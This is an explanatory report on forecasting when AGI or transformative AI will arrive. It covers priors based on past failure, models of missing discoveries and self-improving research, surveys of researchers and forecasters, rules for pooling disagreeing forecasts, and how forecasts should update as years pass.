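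One reader rejected the whole set-up in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report, arguing that a "first trial" of AGI isn't clear-cut and can't have a sensible probability. Davidson argues that nobody has to believe in the trials literally, because they are a convenient way to generate long-tailed distributions over the total effort AGI will take. He also argues that the choice of inputs affects his results far more than the choice of distribution.

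### Counting effort instead of years

Years are a poor measure of effort when a field is growing fast. Davidson therefore also counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years to date as one trial. Research effort in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019. On these figures, one year of AI research counts for about 2.6 years in a typical field.

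Counting more trials per year lowers the chance per trial, because more have already failed, but this is outweighed by the additional trials in each coming year. With the same starting chance of 1 in 300, the past 70 years count as 179 failures. If the field kept growing 11% a year, the probability of success would reach 10% in 21 years instead of 41, and 50% in 187 years instead of 369. No field can keep growing that fast for 187 years, and Davidson assumes growth of about 4% a year after 2036.

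Counting trials by computing power shortens the expected wait further. Each trial is then a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. To compare these trials with research, Davidson uses a seven-year period in which total researcher-years roughly doubled and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold, or about 5.5 doublings. He treats five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 are 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years and 15% counting computing power, although the last figure is higher partly because he gives half the weight to a later start.

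Those estimates rest on spending forecasts from 2021. In his low case, the most expensive training run costs $100 million by 2036, an amount companies passed long ago. Updating the forecasts would raise the chance of arrival during the years of fast growth. It would change the tail less, because trials become scarce again once growth in computing power slows.

Davidson's overall distribution, which mixes the three ways of counting and starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low and high figures for 2100 are 5% and 35%. Even the high figure leaves a 65% chance that AGI arrives in the twenty-second century or later, if at all.

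An upper limit on the computation AGI might need would remove most of this long tail. Davidson cites a rough estimate that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations. Someone who thinks AGI will very probably take less than that can spread 80% of her belief evenly over the 20 powers of ten below it. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model Davidson considered, used about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020. Computing became ten times cheaper roughly every six years between 1956 and 2020. At that pace, with constant spending, the remaining 17 or 18 powers of ten would take about a century. The prior from failure extends for thousands of years because it has no such limit.

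It also leaves out everything people have learned by looking at AI systems. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made its near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the day were plainly far from AGI. Assuming that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. The omitted evidence now suggests that the near-term probabilities are too low. A person who has seen METR's time horizons double every few months is no longer in isolation, and should put the chance of AGI in the next four years well above the prior's 1.1%. She should rely on the prior only to the extent that she suspects those trends don't measure distance to AGI.

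### Missing discoveries

One reason for that suspicion is that AGI may need ideas nobody has had yet. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues for this view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski. Both work on reducing the risk from AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search over a very long time, with rich feedback on how well each design worked. He says researchers have few such ideas, and the ones they have aren't that impressive.

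He supports this with three observations about current systems: they do badly on truly novel tasks, they need far more data than people to learn the same thing, and a person who knew everything they know could do much more with it. He thinks children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word, and that language models don't form concepts this way. He criticizes people who expect AGI soon for seeing AI succeed at more and more tasks and inferring that present research will soon produce success at novel ones, without saying what justifies the inference.

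Demski agreed with all three observations but not with the conclusion. He replied that companies have changed methods before when an old one stopped producing progress. They added training on human feedback in 2022, then in 2024 trained models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. Researchers have also trained language models to the level of GPT-2 on roughly the amount of text a human learns from, which suggests that language models don't inherently need far more data than people do. And a company that fails to overcome an obstacle can try again. Finally, to start an acceleration, AI needs only the human abilities that speed up AI research, and it could then help to develop the rest.

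Some of the evidence in this exchange is now dated. Demski reported that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a hidden, basic logical error. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs. Three manuscripts were removed a day later because of a sign error, and nobody has independently certified all the others. Still, the release makes it hard to maintain that current methods can't produce new results. The arguments about data and about forming one's own concepts hold up better, as does METR's finding, described in the last section, that models did badly at designing useful evaluations.

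To turn the view into numbers, Benson-Tilsen has suggested a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for several steps that must happen one after another, each with the same constant hazard. If each discovery takes 15 years on average, write x = t/15. The chance that k discoveries are still incomplete after t years is

S(t) = e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

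The terms in the brackets correspond to having made none, one, two and so on of the discoveries by then.

| Discoveries still missing | Arrival within 4 years | 50% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 10 years | 35 years |
| Two | 3% | 25 years | 58 years |
| Three | 0.3% | 40 years | 80 years |
| Ten | practically zero | 145 years | 213 years |

If each missing discovery takes 15 years on average, needing three instead of one cuts the chance of arrival within four years by a factor of about 90, because all three would have to come unusually fast. Even if AI assistance cut the average to five years, there would still be only about a 5% chance of making all three discoveries within four years.

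At the late end of the distribution, with three discoveries missing, the 90% point is 80 years away and the chance of waiting more than two centuries is about 0.02%. If a forecaster knows how many steps remain and how long each takes on average, long waits for some steps tend to be offset by short waits for others. A wait of centuries becomes likely enough to matter only if many discoveries are missing, some are far harder than 15 years' work, or the forecaster can't tell whether either is true. A forecaster who gives each row a 25% probability ends up with a 7% chance of arrival within four years, a median of about 35 years and a 23% chance of a wait longer than a century. Nearly all of that 23% comes from the bottom row.

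The low probabilities for the next four years also depend on the claim that several steps to AGI remain, which is stronger than the claim that AGI takes many steps. Davidson tested models in which researchers have to complete several steps in sequence. After about 50 years, their yearly chances came within a factor of two of those in his simple model, because he assumed nothing about how many steps were already complete, and only one might remain. To get 0.3%, Benson-Tilsen's side has to argue that at least three discoveries are missing today. That requires a judgement about what current systems lack, which a list of past breakthroughs can't provide. Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree on this judgement, and Demski admits that his own is unstable. He thinks of superintelligence as decades away after talking with Benson-Tilsen, and as less than ten years away after talking with Daniel Kokotajlo.

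### Growth that barely feeds on itself

Suppose nothing is missing and AI takes over AI research. Growth then accelerates only if λ, the return on extra research effort, exceeds β, the rising difficulty of new improvements. Li and colleagues study what happens when nobody knows whether λ exceeds β, or by how much.

Write ε for λ − β, and g for the growth rate of AI software at the moment when AI takes over. If ε is positive, the equations reach infinite progress after a time

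T = 1 / (εg)

Real progress can't be infinite, so the model breaks down at this date. The tail can stretch so far because ε is in the denominator. Halving ε doubles the wait, and the wait has no upper limit as ε approaches zero.

The wait exceeds t only when ε is smaller than 1/(gt). If the forecaster's probability density for ε just above zero is d, the chance of this is about d/(gt), which again falls as 1/t, so the mean wait is infinite. The prior from past failure has the same kind of tail because in both models the wait is long when some unknown quantity is close to zero, and the forecaster has no grounds for excluding such values.

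The preprint also covers the case where improvements arrive at random times instead of smoothly. This makes the date more uncertain, but if the exponents are known, the chance of a long wait shrinks exponentially with its length. The 1/t tail comes only from not knowing the exponents.

As an illustration, Li and colleagues start with software that doubles in quality every 4.5 months. They choose a prior for the ratio λ/β to match a published estimate, whose 90% interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094. This gives a 74% chance that the ratio is above 1 and an explosion follows. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten. They warn that these figures check their calculation under the chosen prior but don't validate the prior or the interval behind it.

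A distribution can have an infinite mean and still put very little probability on distant dates. Extending the 1/t formula with their constant gives a 0.7% chance of waiting more than a century and a 0.2% chance of waiting more than three. The tail has the same shape as the one derived from past failure, but its scale is months instead of centuries. The wait is also measured from when AI takes over the research, so any time before then must be added.

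In the other 26%, where the ratio is at or below 1, progress continues without accelerating and can take much longer. The table shows how long further software improvements would take after AI takes over, calculated with the same equations for two values of the ratio.

| Further improvement in software | Ratio of exactly 1 | Ratio of 0.727 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 4 years | 11 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 7 years | 87 years |
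| 1,000,000,000-fold | 11 years | about 590 years |

Weak feedback could therefore put some very demanding milestone centuries away. It is much less likely to delay AGI or transformative AI that long, because AI that has fully taken over AI research is probably close to both. A forecaster who uses this argument to support a timeline of several centuries has to explain why at least a further millionfold improvement would be needed.

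The history of such equations is also a reason for caution about early dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population and concluded that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed within a decade or so, which the curve, fitted to past data, did not predict.

### Interruption, slowdown and "never"

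The calculations so far assume that people keep working on AI. Regulation, war, an economic collapse or an agreement between governments could interrupt that work, and only some forecasts account for this. AI Impacts asked the researchers in its survey to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so its 2047 estimate for high-level machine intelligence depends on that assumption. An unconditional forecast, which allows for interruptions and slowdowns, will normally be later, although a war could also speed up military AI.

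Whether a conditional or an unconditional forecast is better depends on what it is for. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know when AI would arrive if it did nothing. An unconditional forecast would include a guess about the government's decision, and might look reassuring only because the forecaster expected the government to act. Someone who wants to know what the world will be like in 2045 needs the unconditional forecast.

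The imaginary forecaster with three hypotheses from the start of this report shows how far the two can diverge. Her original figures assumed no interruption. Suppose she now adds a 30% chance that, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, governments halt all progress for 20 years. Separately, suppose there is a 5% chance of a permanent halt starting on the same date.

| Assumption | By end of 2030 | Median | 2100 or later, or never | 90% point |
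|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 27% | mid-2039 | 21% | 2259 |
| 30% chance of a 20-year halt | 23% | spring 2050 | 22% | 2265 |
| 5% chance of a permanent halt | 26% | late 2040 | 24% | 2423 |

The 20-year halt delays the median by almost 11 years but barely changes the late end of the distribution, since losing 20 years makes little difference if AI was going to take until 2150 anyway. The permanent halt delays the median by little more than a year but the 90% point by 164 years, because it moves probability to "never" rather than to a later date.

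In the example, a halt is equally likely under every hypothesis. But governments seem more likely to impose one when AI looks close and dangerous. If so, a possible halt would lower the probability of early dates more than the table shows, and the conditional and unconditional forecasts would differ most for those dates.

Slowing down without stopping can have a small or a large effect. In the model that Li and colleagues use, diverting a fixed share of AI's research effort from capabilities to safety or other uses only delays an explosion. With their central values, diverting half would lengthen the wait from about 17 months to about 44. A share that rises with capability can prevent the explosion. Diverting 47% of the effort when AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable, would turn runaway growth into ordinary exponential growth. That might postpone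 a demanding threshold by years, but it wouldn't do so by centuries.

"Never" could mean that AGI is impossible or that people never build it. Human brains are good evidence against the first, since they are physical systems with general intelligence. Davidson also considers AGI feasible in principle, but he gives some probability to its being impossible and calculates how past failure should change that probability. If it was 20% in 1956, and a possible AGI had a 1 in 300 chance of being built in the first year, it rises to only 23% by 2020. If the first-year chance was 1 in 10, it rises to 67%, because 64 years without success would be very surprising unless AGI was impossible. Davidson finds such a large increase implausible and takes it as a reason to reject the optimistic 1 in 10 starting point.

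A lasting ban, human extinction or a collapse from which industry doesn't recover could prevent people from ever building AGI. These possibilities have little to do with how hard AGI is to build, and the record of AI research provides almost no evidence of how likely they are. A forecaster has to estimate them separately and should say whether her published numbers include them.

### Decades or centuries

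A forecaster's interval can run for centuries even if she gives little weight to the prior from past failure. If that prior starts at 1 in 300, the chance of no AGI for another century is 369/469, or 79%. A forecaster who gives the prior 13% of her belief, and is otherwise sure that AGI will arrive within a few decades, has a 10% chance of waiting more than a century. If she gives it 18%, she has the same chance of waiting more than three centuries. She can still expect AGI by 2035 in most of the remaining cases.

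She would struggle to defend those figures with a short list of missing discoveries, a 20-year treaty or weak feedback after AI takes over its own research. Each of these can add decades, and a long list of discoveries can add a century or two. To spread a sizeable probability over many centuries, she has to doubt that AI's recent progress shows how far away AGI is, or think that people may stop for good. Otherwise, three centuries is a very long time for a rich civilisation to keep working on a problem it knows it can solve.

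## Combining forecasters who disagree

Few people can judge every argument for early or late arrival themselves, so most rely partly on other people's conclusions. Surveys, expert panels and forecasting websites have collected thousands of these. Their dates for a 50% chance of something like human-level AI range from 2028 to 2098. Only part of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, because the organisers asked different people about different events in different ways.

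### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all of that year's questions matched those of 2016 and 2022, so the forecast dates are roughly comparable. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
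|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) puts the combined 50% point for full automation 122 years from 2016. The median answers were somewhat earlier: 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. For 2023, Adamczewski used the team's method and got 2110 instead of the published 2116.

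Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for machine intelligence hardly moved. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) explains that the expected wait shortened by eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. Over the next two surveys, the forecast date for machine intelligence moved 17 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 66 years earlier, which narrowed the gap between them from 105 years to 56.

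A gap of 56 years is still very hard to explain. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the team put the two questions to different respondents, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, suggests one explanation, which is that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. (Language models drafted most of that report's text, which the researchers then checked and revised.) But the survey's definition requires only that people could build machines to do every job. If the two questions do describe nearly the same event, at least one group of respondents is wrong by decades.

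Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, asking for probabilities at fixed years instead of years at fixed probabilities moved the raw 50% point about two decades later. Sarma and colleagues put the usual effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averages the curves across both forms of the question. The 2042 date therefore combines two sets of answers that might look quite different if reported separately.

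The latest survey's sample may be biased, because only about 10% of those contacted replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 team had checked for response bias and found that most groups replied at similar rates, but such a check can't show whether people with unusual views on timelines were more willing to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

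According to Portfolio, the team thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. If the companies' staff expect AI sooner than academics do, as several of their leaders say they do, 2042 is too late as a summary of the whole field. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026. In those 21 months, METR's time horizons would have doubled three times at the older pace and five times at the recent one.

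### Panels, platforms and polls

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts. In April and May 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defining AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

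The 2050 figure is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is 50% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so an expert who held both median views would give 40% to arrival by 2050, 40% to the rest of the century and 20% to later dates or never. Her overall median would come when the conditional curve reached 62.5%, some time after 2050. (No actual panelist need hold both views, so this is only a rough reading of the panel.)

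The question also asks experts to predict their colleagues' judgments. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will argue until 2040 about whether it has arrived should answer 2040. This avoids the need for a precise test for AGI, but it makes the forecast later by as long as the expert expects the argument to last.

An earlier result from the same panel suggests a much higher probability of short timelines. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. However, a commenter on the announcement compared this figure with the underlying report and concluded that the summary probably misstated the experts' answers, so the 23% is weak evidence until someone settles this.

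Metaculus, a website where the public posts and revises forecasts, gives much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its community forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces a chart in which the average forecast wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Sarma and colleagues note that forecast waits shortened even for questions whose criteria include robotics.

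Respondents to another poll expected AGI even earlier. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results in Romanian. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Only four people (3.9%) said that nobody can build it. Yet 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so a fair number must expect that breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

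The share of people who pick a range in such a poll can differ widely from the probability they give it. If every respondent gave a 40% chance to a wait of more than 25 years and ticked the range that contained their median, nobody would tick "more than 25 years", and that 40% would be missing from the results. We can therefore learn very little about the late tail from the Cybernews poll, which also had a small sample.

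| Group | Event | When asked | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | High-level machine intelligence | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, as most panelists would agree | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
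| AI Impacts respondents | Full automation of labour | December 2024 | 2098 |

The institute's AGI looks easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, since its definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical. Its experts also answered 16 months later, after a period of fast progress. Both differences suggest a date earlier than 2042, but the institute's date is 2050. The panel's need to agree and AI Impacts' instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science may explain some of this, but the two groups probably also hold different views. Nobody can tell how much each factor contributes without asking one group the other's question. The rows of this table are for different events, so their average would not be a forecast for any of them.

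### Two pooling rules

Once forecasters are predicting the same event, the two most useful ways to combine their timelines are to average their probabilities and to average their log-odds. The example that follows uses three invented forecasters, Anna, Ben and Clara.

| | By 2030 | 2031–2099 | Not before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Ben | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Clara | 2% | 38% | 60% |
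| Average of probabilities | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| Average of log-odds | 16% | 47% | 17% |

The first rule needs no explanation. For the second, turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), take the logarithm, average the three logarithms and turn the result back into a probability:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ⅓ [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + ln(p₃/(1 − p₃))]

For arrival by 2030, the odds are 1.5 for Anna, 0.25 for Ben and about 0.02 for Clara. Averaging the logarithms of these odds is equivalent to taking the cube root of their product. This gives combined odds of 0.197, or a probability of 16%.

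The bottom row adds up to only 80% because the rule treats each column as a separate yes-or-no question. One can instead multiply the three probabilities in each column, take the cube root and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which gives 19%, 62% and 19%. Either way, the logarithmic method puts less weight on both ends than plain averaging does. Anna and Clara each give the other's favoured dates a very low probability, so the middle, which nobody rejects, gains relative to the ends.

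Averaging probabilities makes sense when one of the forecasters has roughly the right picture of AI and nobody knows which. Write w for the chance that each of them is right. The probability of arrival by a given date is then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

This is the same calculation that the imaginary forecaster in the first section made with her three hypotheses. It keeps both ends of the distribution because one forecaster's low probability can't cancel another's high one. Anna gives 60% to arrival by 2030 and Clara gives 60% to no arrival before 2100, so with three equal weights the pooled chance of each is at least 20%.

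Averaging log-odds suits a different situation, in which Anna, Ben and Clara have seen the same evidence and share a view of how AI works, but each misjudges the strength of the evidence by a random amount. If the errors are as likely to push the log-odds up as down, averaging tends to cancel them. A group estimating the failure rate of a familiar machine might be in a similar position. A pooled forecast that covered the full spread of their errors would be wider than the evidence justifies.

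Averaging log-odds also gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If Clara lowered her 2% to 0.01%, the pooled chance of arrival by 2030 would fall from 27.3% to 26.7% under averaged probabilities, but from 16% to 3% under averaged log-odds. If she said zero, the log-odds pool would be zero whatever the others thought. A forecaster might have earned that influence on a binary question with a long history of similar cases, but nobody has earned it on the date of transformative AI.

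When the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence, neither average is right, because the evidence should add up. Suppose all three began at a 10% chance by 2030 and reached their present views from independent observations. Adding each forecaster's change in log-odds to the common starting point gives 38%, which is higher than either average. If they began at 20% instead, the same method gives 11%. The lower starting point leads to the higher answer because Anna must then have seen stronger evidence to reach 60%, and Clara weaker evidence against to reach 2%. The method is hard to use in practice because forecasters seldom state their starting points.

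The disagreement about timelines looks mostly like the kind that calls for averaging probabilities. As the previous sections described, people who expect AGI by 2030 and people who expect it next century disagree about whether success on tidy tasks will carry over to messy ones, whether discoveries are missing and what 70 years of failure imply. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. That would be surprising if they differed only in small errors of judgement or in access to facts.

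### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In March 2026, Ord argued from this kind of disagreement that almost everyone should have a broad timeline distribution. He points out that informed people have kept disagreeing for years, even though most of them have shortened their timelines in response to new evidence. They also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge every insight and rule of thumb they bring. A forecaster with a narrow distribution has to think it very unlikely that any of the others sees the matter more clearly than she does, even though an equally capable forecaster would do so about half the time.

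He adds that many of the people on each side have broad distributions. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI and one of the more cautious forecasters, each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart, but the curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that averaging the three forecasters' probabilities would be a reasonable way to combine them. Epoch AI collected leading forecasts the same year, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

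Ord's own curve is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years (2029 to 2126). He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. This is close to the 21% by 2030 in the middle column of the table made by multiplying three steps together, although he used a different method.

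Anna, Ben and Clara illustrate the strength of his first argument. Suppose a reader finds Anna by far the most convincing and splits the remaining weight equally between Ben and Clara. The reader has to give Anna more than 94% of the weight to bring the pooled chance of no arrival before 2100 below 5%. People do take such positions. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in early 2025 expected AI equivalent to a country of geniuses "almost certainly no later than 2030". Anyone that sure has to think that almost everybody who expects it later is wrong.

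The argument supports a wide curve better than any particular one, because the result depends on which forecasters are included. Leaving out Clara lowers the average chance of no arrival before 2100 from 26% to 9%, which shrinks the late tail more than switching to log-odds does. Ord's 10% chance of a wait beyond 2126 seems to come less from Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil than from the broader groups he cites, such as the AI Impacts respondents, whose combined 80% intervals run from years to centuries. Someone who thinks most of those respondents have hardly considered the question could accept all of Ord's reasoning and still end up with a much shorter tail.

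### How far to defer

Some forecasters reply that they have thought about the opposing arguments, and that deferring to the people who make them barely changes their view. This may be true of the median, partly because some of those people expect AI even sooner, but it is less likely to be true of the tail. If Anna gives 30% of the weight to the average of Ben and Clara, her chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 60% to 45%, and her chance of no arrival before 2100 rises from 3% to 13%. Deference has its largest proportional effect on dates that the forecaster had almost ruled out. The move from 3% to 13% could matter more than the change in the median for a plan that must survive a late arrival.

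Scott Alexander's forecast already includes some deference to people who disagree with him. In Astral Codex Ten, he puts a quarter of his probability after 2045 because he might be fundamentally wrong, because he tends to expect that nothing dramatic will happen, and because some smart people think a long wait is possible. One of the views he defers to is "AI as a normal technology", which holds that AI will change the world slowly, as earlier inventions did. He doesn't claim to have his own argument for a date that late.

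However, deference makes published forecasts harder to combine. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each give 30% of the weight to the average of the other two and then announce the result. Their chances of arrival by 2030 become 45%, 23% and 13%. The spread has fallen from 58 points to 32 without anyone learning anything about AI, and after two more rounds it would be under 10. A newcomer might take this for a growing consensus. The average probability stays at 27% throughout, but averaging the log-odds gives 16% before the first round and 25% after it, because Clara's forecast has become less extreme.

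The plain average works only if all the forecasters defer to each other equally. If Ben and Clara each give Anna 30% of the weight and she ignores them both, the average rises to 37%. To prevent this, forecasters can publish the probability they reach from their own reasoning and, for their own decisions, use a separate one that also takes other forecasters' views into account.

Real forecasters influence each other unequally. Abram Demski's median shifts depending on whom he last talked to. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he says that *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, strengthened his present view that superintelligence may come soon. Demski examined its argument before accepting it, so his agreement is some evidence for it. But pooling his forecast with Kokotajlo's as if the two were independent would count part of the evidence twice.

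Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people with unrelated errors. With a correlation of just 0.1, AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents are worth about ten independent ones. The 2,778 who answered in 2023 are also worth about ten, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. Surveying more of the same kind of researcher makes the average opinion more precise, but it hardly makes that opinion more reliable as a guide to the date.

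The correlation is surely above zero. Alexander relies on METR's time-horizon chart and on the AI Futures Project's modelling, and many others who expect AI early use the same chart. If it misleads in the way its critics suspect, these forecasters will all be wrong in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power agree, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because these methods can share errors too. Although they describe the methods as independent, the people who answer the surveys read about the models. Late forecasts can also share errors, for instance if they all start from the same pessimistic prior.

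A partial remedy is to weight lines of reasoning instead of forecasters. If four people share Anna's view because they learned it from the same report, while Ben and Clara each speak for themselves, counting each person equally gives a 44% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 15% chance of none before 2100. Weighting each line of reasoning equally returns these figures to 27% and 26%. However, deciding which forecasters share a line of reasoning requires judging their arguments, which deference was meant to avoid.

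If forecasters could all be wrong in the same way, the truth may lie outside the range of their opinions, so the pooled distribution should be wider than the average of their individual distributions. Shared errors also weaken the case for putting the median in the middle of the pool.

The other serious objection concerns evidence that only some people have examined. Ord treats the forecasters as rough equals, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that they are. He says he has often asked for step-by-step reasoning from people who confidently expect AGI soon, mostly without success. If they can't justify their conclusion, the number of people who share it shouldn't count for much. People who predict early dates can make the same complaint about survey respondents who spend a few minutes on a question outside their specialty.

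A reader who finds a flaw in an argument should give less weight to every forecaster who relies on it. But the weights have to become very unequal before the combined distribution is narrow. If inside evidence persuades the reader to trust Anna three times as much as either Ben or Clara, the pooled chance of arrival by 2030 is 40% and the chance of none before 2100 is still 17%. People with access to better evidence have not so far reached agreement either. Even METR's staff, after seeing confidential data at Anthropic, gave a wide range for how much the company had sped up. An outsider who thinks one side has the better arguments can move the middle of her distribution a long way towards it, but to discard either end she would need evidence that has not yet persuaded most of the people who have studied it.

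## How the distribution should change as time passes and evidence arrives

A forecaster has to revise her distribution even in years when she learns only that transformative AI hasn't arrived. Take the imaginary forecaster who divided her belief among three hypotheses. Suppose she loses touch with the world in January 2027, comes back in January 2032 and hears only that nobody has built transformative AI.

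### Five years without arrival

To update, she multiplies her weight on each hypothesis by the chance of five years without arrival if that hypothesis were true. She then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Weight in 2027 | Chance of no arrival for five years | The two multiplied | Weight in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 40% | 37% | 14.7% | 21% |
| Something is missing | 40% | 86% | 34.4% | 50% |
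| Very far off | 20% | 98.5% | 19.7% | 29% |

Her hazard rate falls from 9.3% to 5.9% a year, and her median moves from mid-2039 to mid-2057. The median was twelve and a half years away in 2027 and is about twenty-five years away after five years of waiting.

She hasn't changed her mind about how AI works, though it can look as if she is making excuses, because her forecast date has moved back by more years than have passed. The hazard under each hypothesis is the same as before, and anyone who read her forecast in 2027 could have calculated the figures for 2032. Her first hypothesis has rightly lost nearly half its weight, because what happened had only a 37% chance under it.

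Moving the date without changing the weights would be an excuse. If she still used 40/40/20 in 2032, she would again give 31% to arrival within five years, when the correct figure is 21%, and she could repeat that forecast every five years forever. To justify keeping the old weights, she would need other evidence that is about two and a half times as likely if current methods suffice as if they don't. Five years in which AI systems kept mastering longer tasks might be evidence that strong. But she would have to name the evidence and accept that five years of stagnation would have been evidence against current methods sufficing.

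A forecaster who is certain that the hazard is constant at 5.5% a year is unusual, because her median date for AI stays twelve and a half years away however long she waits. This follows from her assumptions, but if AI still hasn't arrived after 50 years, an outcome to which she gave a 6% chance, she should suspect that those assumptions are wrong.

In general, a year that brings no arrival and no other news moves the median later by about

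h(now) / h(median)

years, where h(median) is the hazard she expects at the median date. The imaginary forecaster's hazard is 9.3% in January 2027 and would be 3.1% at her median in 2039, so her median at first slips three years for every year that passes. Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve had a hazard of about 10% a year for the next few years and about 15% around his median in 2030. On that curve, an uneventful year moves the median by about eight months. If a published median slips much further than its own curve implies, something besides the calendar has moved it.

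### Revisions a forecaster can see coming

In 2027 the imaginary forecaster gives 52% to arrival by the end of 2040, and she can already work out what she will think in 2032. There is a 31% chance that AI arrives in the first five years, which would raise the 52% to 100%. There is a 69% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 30%. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives

0.31 × 100% + 0.69 × 30% = 52%

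Her possible future beliefs must average out to her present one, whether they change because time passes or because she sees other evidence. If she expects next year's models to make her, on average, more confident of arrival by 2040, she already has a reason to be more confident and should raise the 52% today.

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to the median date. The median can drift later predictably, because the outcomes that balance the drift are the ones in which AI arrives and the forecasting stops. A date that keeps moving later is therefore not enough to show that the forecaster made a mistake, and a long run of moves earlier is a better reason to suspect one.

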